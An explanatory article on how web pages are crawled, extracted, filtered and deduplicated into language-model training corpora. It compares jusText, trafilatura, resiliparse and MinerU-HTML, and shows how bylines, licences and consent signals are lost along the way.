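# Web data extraction for AI training and the provenance of training data

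## How a web page becomes training data, and what provenance means

Web data extraction is the automatic selection of useful content from web pages, such as the text of a news article or the rows of a price list. Search engines and price-comparison sites have relied on it for decades. Developers of language models now run it over billions of pages, because these models learn by predicting text and need trillions of words to do so. The software that does the selecting, called an extractor, keeps the part of a page its makers judged worth keeping and discards the rest, which often includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence.

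Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who made it, on what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a practical test: can a developer show how they obtained every source and under what terms? Usually they cannot, and the same work describes the provenance of most large training corpora (collections of text assembled for training) as thinly documented. A developer without that record cannot credit an author whose licence requires credit, and will struggle to find an author's work to remove it.

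### The crawl

A crawler is a program that requests web pages, saves them, and follows their links to further pages. Builders of open training corpora usually start from Common Crawl rather than crawl the whole web themselves. Common Crawl is a nonprofit founded in 2007 whose free archive holds over 300 billion pages, and it adds a new crawl roughly every month. According to its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, the latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November and holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. Nobody sorts the pages by copyright status, personal information or quality at this stage.

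Before a crawler visits, site owners can list the pages it should not fetch in a file named robots.txt at the top level of the site. They can set rules for specific crawlers by name, and some sites refuse Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, this way. The file is only a request and does not block a crawler that ignores it.

Take an invented page from an invented local paper, the *Skerry Post*. Its robots.txt file has two lines:

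```
User-agent: ModelBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a crawler, here an imaginary one that an AI company runs. The second tells it to stay away from every page on the site. CCBot does not appear in the file, so Common Crawl may fetch the page, whose HTML looks like this in simplified form:

```html
<html>
<head><title>Winter ferry times - Skerry Post</title></head>
<body>
  <nav>Home | News | Tides | Subscribe</nav>
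  <article>
    <header>
      <h1>Winter ferry times</h1>
      <p>By Ruth Okell, 3 November 2026</p>
    </header>
    <p>The first boat now leaves at these times.</p>
    <table>
      <tr><td>Weekdays</td><td>07:40</td></tr>
      <tr><td>Sundays</td><td>10:15</td></tr>
    </table>
    <img src="//img.example/ferry.jpg"
         alt="The ferry leaving harbour at dawn">
  </article>
  <footer>
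    © 2026 Skerry Post. Text under
    <a rel="license" href="…/by-nc/4.0/">CC BY-NC 4.0</a>
  </footer>
</body>
</html>
```

Sites write their pages in HTML, which marks each piece of content with a pair of tags. The pieces nest inside one another, and a browser reads the tags to build a tree called the DOM (document object model). In this tree, the body branches into a menu, an article and a footer. The article has its own branches for the byline, the table and the photograph. Most extractors work on the DOM, keeping some branches and cutting others.

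The article is the main content, the part the page exists to show. The menu and footer are boilerplate, a term that also covers adverts, notices and anything else a site repeats from page to page. HTML gives only weak hints about which is which. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points out that HTML mainly lays out a page on a screen and conveys little about what the parts mean.

In the example, the photograph is stored on a different server from the page, so its address differs from the page's. The image file also has a copyright field that names the photographer, Dai Prosser. Cameras and editing programs write such fields in a standard format called EXIF. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of consent in image datasets, counts a filled-in copyright field as a sign that the owner claims rights. The HTML does not show that the field exists, and the alt text, which describes the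 picture for people who cannot see it, does not mention Prosser.

### WARC, WET and the extractor

Common Crawl distributes each page in more than one format. A WARC record is the raw form, with the page's address, the time of the fetch, the technical headers the server sent and the complete HTML. A WET record holds the address, the date and the plain text without the HTML. A third format, WAT, holds links and other metadata. The WARC files of the November 2026 crawl take up 87.78 tebibytes in compressed form and the WET files 6.03, which is a good reason to prefer WET when disk space is limited. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) notes that C4, an early and widely used training corpus, was built from WET files.

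WET files omit a page's HTML tags but keep its boilerplate, which is a drawback. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes the contents as the page's "body text", which is accurate only in the HTML sense, where the body includes the menus. The sample record in Common Crawl's *Get Started* comes from Wikipedia's article on Saturn. After the title, it runs "Jump to content", "Main menu", "move to sidebar", "hide", and continues through the donation link and the language list with no text about the planet.

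*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tests directly whether the extraction method affects a model. Its team trained one model on WET text and another on text they had extracted from the WARC files with the open-source tool trafilatura. They used 28 billion tokens for each, with almost no other filtering, and the second model did clearly better. Running an extractor over raw HTML is relatively costly, but it has become normal practice. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, avoided WET because of its leftover menu text.

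The choice of extraction software can halve the amount of text taken from a crawl, though few readers of a model's documentation would notice that choice. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports about 100 billion tokens per crawl with simple tag removal and 45 billion with trafilatura. The missing 55 billion tokens may not all be junk, because extractors also lose real content.

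Extractors work in four main ways. The most common is to follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as removing blocks that consist mostly of links. The second uses a small language model to label each block of the page as main content or something else, as MinerU-HTML does. In the third, which the SCRIBES project uses, a language model writes a short program, called an extraction script, that pulls the chosen data out of every page with the same layout. The fourth ignores the page's underlying code and uses a model such as olmOCR to convert an image of the page into text. This suits PDFs and scans.

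### Filtering, deduplication and tokens

Extracted text still needs a lot of processing before it becomes a training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full counts for these steps. The team started with 252.6 billion documents, using text extracted from the WARC files of 104 Common Crawl releases.

The Olmo team filtered the documents first. Software removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. It then used a small classifier to identify the language of each remaining document and kept those containing English. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a similar pipeline in which only about 40% of documents were classified as English. Together, the Olmo team's filters removed 84.6% of its documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

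Deduplication followed in three rounds. The first removed exact copies, which cut what was left by 67%. The second removed near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers and footers, and brought the total down to 9.8 billion. The third searched inside documents for any stretch of 500 bytes or more, roughly eighty words, that occurred more than once, and deleted the repeats while leaving at least one copy in the corpus.

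These rounds also affect provenance. From each group of near-copies, the Olmo team kept the document with the latest crawl date. Suppose that another site copies Okell's ferry article, drops the byline, and is crawled by CCBot a week after the *Skerry Post*. The team would keep the copy and delete the original. The text really did appear at the remaining address, but that address leads to the wrong publisher. The third round has a similar effect on long notices because it is designed to delete repeated text, such as a hundred-word legal footer that appears on ten thousand pages.

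Finally, software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and gives each a number. The Olmo web pool came to about 8 trillion tokens in 9.7 billion documents. Of these documents, 3.15 billion contributed to the final training mix, about one in eighty of those that came out of the extractor. The team sorted the pool by topic and scored it for quality so that it could draw more heavily on the better parts. The model trains on the tokens, so if the page address is stored in a separate field of the dataset, it is not used in training.

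### The parts of provenance

A usable record of provenance has six parts: the source address, the author, the licence, the date, any consent signal, and the processing history. A consent signal is any statement by a site or an author about whether others may collect the material or train on it. Each part is stored in a different place, so some can be lost while others are kept. The table below shows what happens to each part on the *Skerry Post* page, with an extra row for the photograph's copyright field.

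| Part | Where it sits | WARC record of the page | WET record | Extracted main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | crawler's own notes | yes | yes | only if the developer copies it across |
| Author | byline | yes | yes, as an unmarked line | depends on the extractor |
| Licence | footer | wording and link | wording only | usually lost |
| Date | byline; crawler's notes | both dates | both dates | depends on the extractor |
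| Consent signal | robots.txt | no, a separate file | no | no |
| Processing history | nowhere on the page | details of the fetch | a pointer to the WARC record | only if the developer keeps a log |
| Photographer's copyright field | inside the image file | a link to the image | no | no |

Common Crawl archives robots.txt files separately from web pages, so a developer who downloads only the page records doesn't get the sites' refusals. A developer who also fetches the robots.txt files must still decide what a refusal of ModelBot means for a copy that CCBot collected. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 shows how this can arise. The institute's own crawler, AI2Bot, gathered the academic PDFs for the model, and according to the Olmo 3 report, it obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. The model's web pages came through Common Crawl. If a site had refused only AI2Bot, its pages could still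 have reached the model through Common Crawl.

The crawl date shows when CCBot visited a page, which may be decades after the page was published. For the publication date, developers depend on the extractor. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a recent web corpus, reports that the fast extractor resiliparse does not return this date reliably, so it also uses trafilatura to get it. In its comparison of five corpora, *CORTEX* marks metadata extraction as present only in its own.

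No web page contains the processing history of its text, so someone has to record which extractor ran, with which settings, which filters followed, and whether anyone translated or shortened the text. Small details such as the crawl date can also matter. Common Crawl truncates any item above a size limit, which was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has been 5 mebibytes since, so a long document from an older crawl may be cut short. A developer who knows the date can allow for this.

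### Copyright, licence, consent and lawful access

Arguments about training data often run together four separate things. A document can have any one of them without the others.

Copyright is ownership of the expression in a work. It arises when someone writes the text or takes the picture, whether or not a notice appears beside it. A licence is permission from the owner to use the work on stated terms. The CC BY-NC licence in the *Skerry Post* footer covers only the text, which others may copy for non-commercial purposes if they credit the author. Prosser's photograph is in copyright and has no licence, although a program that searched the page for "CC BY" would find those letters a few lines below the picture.

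The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which presents a collection of openly licensed text for training a Dutch model, describes footers in which the licence applies only to the icons on the site. An automatic search can mistake such a page for openly licensed text.

Consent is a person's agreement to a particular use. Someone who put essays online under a permissive licence in 2010 agreed that others might copy them with credit, but may not have agreed to their use in training a language model. Many would say they had not considered it. In that case there is a licence without consent, at least in the everyday sense of the word. Consent can also come from the wrong person. The *Skerry Post* leaves CCBot off its list and so raises no objection to Common Crawl fetching the ferry page, but Prosser, who owns the picture on that page, has expressed no view.

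Lawful access concerns how the developer got the copy. Usually the developer reads a page that its publisher shows to everyone, which does not imply consent to anything further. In June 2026, US news publishers told Common Crawl to stop scraping their sites and delete its archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). They did not accept that a crawler's ability to read their pages settled what it could do with the copies. Common Crawl publishes a register of the legal opt-out requests it has received. In the rarer opposite case, the licence is valid but the access is unlawful, for example if someone breaks into a password-protected server to copy a report under a fully open licence. A newspaper from 1850 in a public library's online collection can be accessed lawfully and needs no licence because it is out of copyright.

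The European Union has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) explains that this exception could perhaps cover model training if the developer has lawful access and the rightholder has not opted out. Where the exception applies, the developer needs no licence. However, the text of a page that reaches the model doesn't show how the developer got access to it or whether the rightholder opted out. The paper also says that training is too opaque for outsiders to know whether developers meet these conditions.

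### Why notices go missing

Publishers tend to put copyright notices and licences in the header or footer, with everything else that applies to the whole site. The GPT-NL team found most of their permissive licences there. Extractors are designed to remove headers and footers, so an extractor that works well by the usual standard of clean article text will delete the notice, even if no one intends to harm authors.

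*DataComp-LM* (2024) prints the full text that three tools extract from one page, a 1990 *New York Times* list of antiques markets. The WET version has the list among menus and, near the bottom, a copyright line for The New York Times Company and the words "Terms of Service". Resiliparse drops the copyright line and "Terms of Service" but keeps the publication date and the newspaper's name. Trafilatura returns only the list, so a reader could not tell who published it or when. This is only one page, but the averages over about 900,000 pages follow the same order, with 6,580 characters per page for WET, 3,227 for resiliparse and 2,901 for trafilatura. The paper lists copyright statements and navigation bars among the lines in WET files that have little value for training.

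Extraction can also remove bylines. MinerU-HTML, Ma and colleagues' tool, deletes every header element before its model labels anything. On the *Skerry Post* page, that element contains the headline and Ruth Okell's name.

The loss also undermines later attempts to respect copyright. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered existing training datasets to remove records containing a © symbol, "All rights reserved" or a licence statement. This text had already been through extraction, so the filter misses protected articles whose footers the extractor cut, and catches mainly those from sites with clumsier layouts, where the footer was left in. The developers also blocked a list of publishers' domains, which catches some of what the filter misses, but only from sites that someone thought to list.

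The obvious remedy is to read the licence before discarding the boilerplate. The pipeline in Habernal, Zayed and Gurevych's *C4Corpus* did this a decade ago. A newer tool, C5, which supplied web text for the GPT-NL corpus, examines the page's whole tree and notes where each licence appears and whether several conflict. Sites could help by marking licences in a form that software can read, like the `rel="license"` label in the ferry page's footer. Several standards for this exist, but *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) names poor adoption as a major drawback of many.

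Reading the licence first takes little work, but making sure it is right takes a lot. C5 found 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch text on pages with some Creative Commons licence. The GPT-NL team wanted no false positives, so they dropped the more restrictive licences, required the notice to be in the header or footer, checked the larger domains by hand, and kept only the domains they had verified. This left 37 million words. Much of the text they discarded may have had a valid licence but come from sites too small for anyone to check.

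## Three rule-based extractors applied to the same crawl

Developers who extract their own text for large open corpora mostly use jusText, trafilatura or resiliparse, which are all free rule-based tools. Models trained on the three tools' output score similarly on standard tests, so developers have tended to pick one tool and run it on every page. In 2026, Li and colleagues at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington ran all three on the same crawled pages. Most of the pages that made it through the pipeline did so with only one of the tools.

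### How each tool chooses text

Jan Pomikálek wrote jusText at Masaryk University in Brno to collect full sentences for linguists. The program splits a page into blocks wherever the HTML starts a new paragraph, heading, list item or table cell. It then measures each block's length, the share of its text inside links, and the share of its words that are stopwords (common function words such as "the", "of" and "and"). Stopwords make up about a third of ordinary English prose but are scarce in menus and lists.

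NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext*, a manual page for a data-processing toolkit, lists jusText's thresholds. A block with more than 20% of its text in links counts as boilerplate. A block of over 200 characters counts as main content if at least 32% of its words are stopwords. Blocks under 70 characters are boilerplate if they contain any link and are otherwise left for a second pass, along with intermediate blocks such as a short paragraph of prose. In that pass, jusText classifies each undecided block by the blocks around it, because article text and boilerplate both tend to come in runs. turbohtml's *From justext*, a guide for programmers switching from jusText to turbohtml, points out as a difference that jusText does not try to find the article first.

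Trafilatura relies much more on the page's layout. In *Trafilatura*, Barbaresi (2021) describes how the program first deletes parts of the page whose tags or labels mark them as clutter, such as a division labelled "nav". It then looks for the labels that common publishing systems give to the article itself, such as "entry-content", and checks what it finds for length and link density. If the result looks faulty, it tries two other extractors, one of which is jusText, and chooses between the versions mainly by length. If nothing has worked, it gathers any stray text that might be useful.

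In the current Trafilatura source code, jusText runs as a fallback when the result is under 250 characters or when a longer result still contains a footer or menu. When such clutter remains, jusText's version can replace the original even if it is only a third as long. A leftover footer can therefore cause a page to lose its tables, because jusText rarely keeps them.

Resiliparse does much less work. It removes elements whose tags or labels match patterns for menus, sidebars, footers and some adverts, and keeps the remaining visible text. Its compiled code is fast. *DataComp-LM* measured its speed at 4.55 megabytes per second on each processor core, compared with 0.56 for trafilatura.

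*DataComp-LM* chose it for that speed. RefinedWeb and FineWeb used trafilatura. Nemotron-CC chose jusText over trafilatura because more of jusText's output passed its quality filter. *The Pile* (2021) also used jusText. Its team had planned to build a benchmark for extractors but lacked the resources, so they judged the tools by looking at their output. jusText discarded more text than many other tools, which the team accepted because Common Crawl was so large. RedPajama and Dolma avoided the choice by using WET files, as C4 had. None of these reasons concerns copyright notices, although publishers have alleged in court that a developer chose its extractor because it removed them.

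### The ferry page under each tool

The invented *Skerry Post* article is too short to test the extractors fairly. Every block on the page is under 70 characters, so jusText would have no long paragraph to start from and would probably return nothing. The whole article is just over 100 characters, which would trigger trafilatura's fallbacks. Suppose the article also has two ordinary paragraphs above the timetable.

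JusText keeps the two paragraphs and deletes the footer, because the licence link makes up more than a quarter of the footer's text. Each cell of the timetable is a separate block, and "Weekdays" and "07:40" are too short to classify alone. They sit between good prose and a rejected footer, and jusText normally drops short blocks in that position. A longer cell is not much more likely to be kept, since tables hold names and numbers and few stopwords. The tool is meant to remove tables, and its home page at Masaryk's Natural Language Processing Centre, *JusText*, lists them alongside navigation and advertisements.

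Trafilatura includes tables by default, so the timetable should survive as a Markdown table. It removes the footer, including the licence line. Barbaresi tested the tool on 500 pages, mostly German, by checking whether it kept pieces of text that people had marked as part of the article and dropped pieces they had marked as clutter. The target text excluded the footer, so keeping the licence line would have lowered a tool's score.

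A developer can still get the licence from Trafilatura another way, through an option in its source code that prints a header above the text with whatever title, author, address, date and licence it can find. Ruth Okell's name and the CC BY-NC licence might appear there. But Trafilatura's *Python usage* gives plain text without metadata as the default, and Li and colleagues ran the tool with its default settings. Developers who made a corpus that way could have kept some provenance but didn't use the option.

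Whether resiliparse keeps the footer depends on its `main_content` option. The sample page in Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* ends with the line "Copyright (C) 2021 Foo Bar". The basic mode keeps this line, while turning on `main_content` removes it along with the menu. The option would also remove the *Skerry Post* footer, and both Li and colleagues and the *DataComp-LM* team had it on. Both modes keep the timetable as a row of words and times separated by spaces.

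Two of the three tools keep the timetable, and none keeps the licence line with the settings Li and colleagues used.

### One crawl, three sets of surviving pages

Li and colleagues started from the raw WARC records behind the *DataComp-LM* team's corpus. They extracted the text once with each of the three tools and put each version through the same filters and deduplication. They then compared which pages were left, using the identifier and date that Common Crawl gives each record. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one.

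The same filter can keep a page in one version and reject it in another because it sees only the text that the extractor has made from the page. The main filter in this pipeline is a small classifier that scores each document for quality from its words, and the pipeline keeps the top 11%. On the ferry page, resiliparse would pass on two paragraphs and a list of sailing times, while jusText would pass on the paragraphs alone, so the two versions will get different scores. The cut-off also depends on the scores of all the other pages processed by the same extractor, so a page's rank can change even if its own text does not.

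Deduplication adds some randomness. When two sites carry nearly the same article, the software keeps one copy arbitrarily. It might keep the first site's copy in the jusText version and the second's in the resiliparse version. Each page would then count as surviving under only one extractor, even though no filter had treated them differently. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues combined the three sets and deduplicated them again. That removed 7–8% of the tokens, so chance of this kind probably explains only a small part of the 61%.

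### Yield and benchmark scores

The three sets overlap so little that a developer can get more text from the same crawl by combining them, as Li and colleagues did at several scales. When a page survived in more than one version, the method that gave the most text kept the first available in the order resiliparse, trafilatura, jusText. The table shows the results of their largest experiment. CORE_V2 is an average over 22 language tests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

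| Extractors | Share that the quality filter keeps | Tokens (billions) | CORE_V2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | top 11% | 386 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse | top 15% | 540 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Resiliparse | top 18% | 650 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three | top 11% of each | 565 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three | top 11% for resiliparse, 15% for the others | 662 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 71%, from 386 to 662 billion tokens, depends on a looser filter for trafilatura and jusText. With the same 11% cut-off for all three extractors, the gain is about 46%, from 386 to 565 billion. After the second round of deduplication, the best gain falls to 58%. These are all large gains from text the developer has already downloaded.

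The third row of the table shows the effect of loosening the filter instead of combining extractors. With resiliparse alone and the filter loosened to 18%, the yield is almost as high as that of the best combination, but the MMLU score drops to 47.4, against 50.8 for the combined set. Combining extractors therefore seems to recover better pages than loosening the filter does. Still, both combined sets in the table have slightly lower MMLU scores than the original 386 billion tokens, and it would be an overstatement to say that the extra text improved anything at this scale. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because every model in the table trained on 276 billion tokens and even the smallest set had more than that.

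Developers gain more from the extra text that combining extractors provides when they are close to running out of web text. Li and colleagues trained smaller models on a quarter of one raw pool. The model trained on resiliparse's output alone went through its data 15 times and scored 30.8 on CORE_V2, while the model trained on the larger of the combined sets went through its data about nine times and scored 33.5. On the full pool, the scores were nearly the same, at 33.9 for resiliparse and 33.8 for the combination.

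The standard tests do not show which single extractor is best. In the smallest experiment, trafilatura led resiliparse on CORE_V2 by 29.6 to 28.5. After Li and colleagues had run each three times, the averages were 28.6 and 28.3, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7, so the original lead was mostly luck. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs for the larger models, so differences of half a point in the table above mean very little.

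*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also found that the choice among the three extractors makes little difference to the average score. jusText scored 44.7, trafilatura 44.3 and resiliparse 44.0. WET files scored well below them at 40.6, much as they did in the FineWeb team's test.

### Tables and code

An average over language tests can hide a skill that a model never learned. To look for such a gap, Li and colleagues collected pages with tables of data, not just tables used for layout. They chose the pages from the raw HTML before running any extractor, which keeps the comparison fair. From these pages, resiliparse extracted 62 billion tokens, trafilatura 59 billion and jusText 21 billion.

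They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models, each on a mixture of one-fifth table pages and four-fifths ordinary web text, and tested them on WikiTableQuestions, which asks questions about tables from Wikipedia. The scores were 11.9 for the model trained on resiliparse's text, 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. A model that had trained on twice as many tokens but seen no table pages scored 1.1, only slightly below the jusText model.

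Trafilatura's low score is harder to explain, since it does keep tables. On one page about a Pokémon, it kept the column headings but lost most of the contents of the cells. Resiliparse ran some columns together on that page but kept the data. To check whether the test favoured resiliparse's plain spacing over trafilatura's Markdown, Li and colleagues presented the test tables in seven formats. Resiliparse's model did best in every one, including Markdown, and still did best when they varied the share of table pages in the mixture. They could not rule out that some other difference, such as how each tool treats the text around a table, plays a part.

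A score of 11.9 is still poor. But a separate experiment added resiliparse's table pages to the last stretch of a model's training, and that model scored 22.4, compared with 5.0 for the original model and 29.3 for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Scores on the standard tests fell by a point or less. The original model had been weak at tables largely because of its training text, and ordinary benchmarks had not revealed this weakness.

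The choice of extractor made less difference for computer code than for tables. JusText often deletes code blocks because they contain few stopwords. Trafilatura keeps some of them but tends to remove the line breaks and indentation, while resiliparse preserves both. Li and colleagues added pages with code to the last stage of a model's training and tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in five languages. The average score was 25.0 with resiliparse, 24.0 with trafilatura and 21.4 with jusText. Without any code pages it was 22.5, so adding jusText's version lowered the average by 1.1 points. In models trained from scratch, jusText again came last, but none of the three versions did better than leaving the pages out. All the models also learned from ordinary source code, which may be why the extractor mattered less.

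### Whose pages get in

The choice of extractor also affects some websites much more than others. Li and colleagues looked at domains with at least 50 surviving pages. A single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages in 26.7% of these domains, and for at least 80% in 7.6% of them. Such domains should be rare if differences between the tools were spread evenly over the web.

Suppose a newspaper, the *Skerry Post*, publishes mainly ferry times and tide tables. It could be well represented in a corpus made with resiliparse and almost absent from one made with jusText, even if both developers started from the same crawl and published the same list of crawled domains. An editor who finds the newspaper in Common Crawl's index learns only that CCBot fetched the pages. To find out whether a model trained on them, the editor would need to know what text the pipeline kept, which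 few developers publish.

Counts of crawled pages can also mislead people who study a corpus from outside. If the extractor and filter favour some kinds of page, the number of crawled pages that come from news sites, or from sites that refuse AI crawlers, can be a poor guide to what is in the training text. A developer who switches to a combination of extractors will recover pages that a single tool missed, without crawling anything new. Li and colleagues warn that this may bring in more personal information and copyrighted material.

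Naming the extractor in a corpus's documentation helps but is not enough, because the same name can refer to different rules. Li and colleagues used trafilatura 2.0.0, and its code has changed since. NVIDIA's toolkit adds a stopword test to trafilatura that drops any paragraph with too few function words. Its resiliparse wrapper has a similar test, set at 32%. A line such as "Weekdays 07:40" has no stopwords, so the ferry timetable would probably be dropped, even though the documentation could accurately name the extractor as resiliparse.

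## MinerU-HTML: a small language model that marks the main content

MinerU-HTML, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in December 2025, uses a small language model to label each block of a page "main" or "other" and keeps only the "main" blocks. Two papers from the laboratory describe the system. Ma and colleagues focus on AICC, a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens that they made from two Common Crawl releases using MinerU-HTML. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dripper*, give more detail about the model, which they call Dripper. Both papers report the same training experiment, so neither independently confirms the other.

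### Simplifying, labelling and rebuilding a page

The raw HTML of an average page in the team's tests is about 45,000 tokens long, which is a lot for a small model to process, so the software first shortens the page. It deletes scripts, styling instructions, and all header and aside elements. According to the fuller description by Liu and colleagues, it also deletes menus, footers, hidden elements, and anything the site's designer gave a name containing a word such as "nav" or "footer".

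Next, the software cuts the page into blocks wherever a browser would start a new line, but keeps each data table or list in one piece. If a block is long, the model receives only a sample of it, such as the first 200 characters of a paragraph or a few cells of a table. These steps shorten the average page to between 5,700 and 7,000 tokens, depending on which paper reports the figure.

The software also keeps a full-length copy of the page, divided into the same blocks with the same numbers. The model labels the blocks in the short copy, and the software takes the matching "main" blocks from the full copy. The software can therefore extract a whole timetable of 200 sailings even though the model received only a few of its rows. It then converts the result to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings, tables and code.

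Liu and colleagues built the first version of the model by further training Qwen3-0.6B, a general-purpose model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 986,442 web pages. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, had labelled the pages, almost all of which were in English or Chinese.

A language model normally writes by giving a score to every token in its vocabulary and picking one of the likelier ones. Qwen3 has about 152,000 tokens to choose from. MinerU-HTML blocks all of them except "main" and "other" at each point where a label is due, and it fixes the numbers and punctuation in between. For a page with three blocks, the output might be:

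```
{"1": "main", "2": "main", "3": "other"}
```

A later version shortens this to `1main2main3other`, which saves time. In that version, restricting the tokens raised the benchmark score only from 87.3 to 87.8. The restriction's main benefit is that the software can always read the answer.

The table below shows what should happen to the invented *Skerry Post* page. The last column is for a version that has the same text but replaces the nav, header and footer elements with plain containers that have uninformative names. The labels follow the team's instructions, but the model could depart from them.

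| Part of the page | Page as written | Same page in plain containers |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | deleted before labelling | other |
| Headline | deleted before labelling | main |
| Byline and date | deleted before labelling | other |
| Opening sentence | main | main |
| Timetable | main | main |
| Photograph and alt text | main | main |
| Footer with copyright and licence | deleted before labelling | other |

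A better model would not save the headline of the page as written, since that text never reaches it.

### Labelling compared with generating

A language model can also write out the cleaned text itself. ReaderLM-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Jina AI, takes in raw HTML and generates the page as Markdown. Such a model can repeat passages or produce sentences that were never on the page. MinerU-HTML's model cannot do this because it supplies only labels, and all the text in the output comes from the page. Liu and colleagues also estimate that their method needs 4.4% of the computation that generating the text from raw HTML would take.

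However, leaving text out can make an extract misleading even when every word in it comes from the original page. Suppose the *Skerry Post* had put a notice in an aside element saying there were no Sunday sailings until March. MinerU-HTML would delete the notice and keep the timetable, and a model trained on the result would learn of a 10:15 boat that was not running.

The model also mislabels some of the blocks it does receive. On average, 82% of the blocks it marks as main content are correct, and it finds 91% of the main-content blocks. Ma and colleagues looked at pages where their tool had returned far less text than trafilatura. Their tool had often missed part of the article, although in some cases trafilatura had kept adverts.

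The first model could accept only 32,000 tokens, and the software has an option to use trafilatura for longer pages. With that option on, a corpus labelled "MinerU-HTML" would contain some text extracted by trafilatura. Version 1.1, from March 2026, should need this fallback less often because its new base model, Tencent's Hunyuan 0.5B, accepts 256,000 tokens, according to OpenDataLab's *MinerU-HTML-v1.1-hunyuan0.5B-compact*.

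### Bylines, dates and licence lines

MinerU-HTML is meant to remove the byline and date from a news article. The instructions DeepSeek-V3.2 followed when labelling the training pages list author names and publication times as "other". They make an exception where such details describe the subject of the page, such as the author of a book on a bookseller's site or the time of an event. When in doubt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to choose "other".

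The team also built a benchmark, WebMainBench, for which people marked the main content of several thousand pages by hand. Their rules exclude copyright footers, usernames and timestamps, but keep author information on academic papers. The rules do not mention licences, so a licence in a footer is removed with the footer, and it is unclear whether one on its own line inside an article would be kept. A licence sentence at the end of a long paragraph is more likely to survive, because the software keeps or drops each paragraph as a whole.

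The rule on usernames matters most for forums, where it keeps the posts but removes the names of the people who wrote them. WebMainBench includes 30 pages from Stack Exchange's politics forum, where posts are under a Creative Commons licence that requires crediting the author. An extractor with a perfect score would return those posts without their authors' names.

Each record in the AICC corpus includes the page's full address, the crawl it came from and the extraction method, according to the list of fields that Ma and colleagues give on the dataset's page. There is no field for an author, a date or a licence. Their sample record, a humour site's article about a giant centipede, includes the name and date on a tweet that the article quotes, but not the name of the article's author.

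With the address and the crawl, a developer could check Common Crawl's copy for the missing notice. The released corpus has 4.84 billion records, so software would have to do this. The laboratory licenses the whole dataset under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with credit. This licence cannot change the terms of the pages in the dataset, so the *Skerry Post*'s text would still be for non-commercial use only.

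### One page per template

Liu and colleagues measured the model's speed at 3.08 pages per second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a single A100 would need about 3,100 years to process the 300 billion pages in Common Crawl. Sites build many pages from the same template, and Ma and colleagues use this to avoid most of the work.

Their software groups the pages of each subdomain by the structure of their DOM trees. From each group, or cluster, it picks one page with a wide variety of tags and a deep, broad tree, and the model labels that page. The software then turns the labels into rules about positions in the tree. It writes these as XPath expressions or CSS selectors, two standard notations for pointing to elements on a page. For the *Skerry Post*, the rules might look like this:

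```
keep    /html/body/article/p
keep    /html/body/article/table
keep    /html/body/article/img
remove  /html/body/article/header
remove  /html/body/footer
```

An ordinary processor can apply these rules to every other page in the cluster without running the model again. The model does not write the rules, whereas in SCRIBES a language model writes the whole extraction script.

Ma and colleagues count about 1.2 billion clusters among 300 billion pages, an average of 250 pages per cluster. The model has to label only one page in 250, which cuts its computing time from 3,100 years on one A100 to about 12 years, or four and a half days on a thousand A100s. The paper also describes a typical cluster as having thousands of pages. That doesn't fit an average of 250 unless it refers to the large clusters that contain most of the pages, in which case many of the others must be very small.

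However, one wrong label can affect a whole cluster. If the model marks a box of safety warnings as "other" on the chosen page, the rule will remove that box from every page with the same layout. Ma and colleagues state that the rules work as well as labelling each page separately, but they report no separate score for the rules. They could not have measured this on WebMainBench, which averages fewer than 1.5 pages per domain.

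### Benchmark scores

Ma and colleagues used a version of WebMainBench with 7,887 pages. They drew 90% of the pages at random from Common Crawl and the rest from popular sites. The main measure, ROUGE-N F1, compares runs of five tokens in the extractor's output with those in the text that people marked. It combines precision (how much of the output is correct) with recall (how much of the correct text the extractor found). The code, formula and table scores come from a subset of 545 pages and measure how closely each item matches a hand-checked version. All scores in the table are out of 100.

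| Test | MinerU-HTML | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMainBench, all pages | 81.8 | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| WebMainBench, forums and Q&A | 76.7 | 57.5 | 53.5 |
| Code blocks | 90.9 | 13.1 | 6.4 |
| Formulas | 94.0 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| Table structure | 73.9 | 34.1 | 2.3 |
| WCEB, a collection of older benchmarks | 80.0 | 78.3 | 72.3 |

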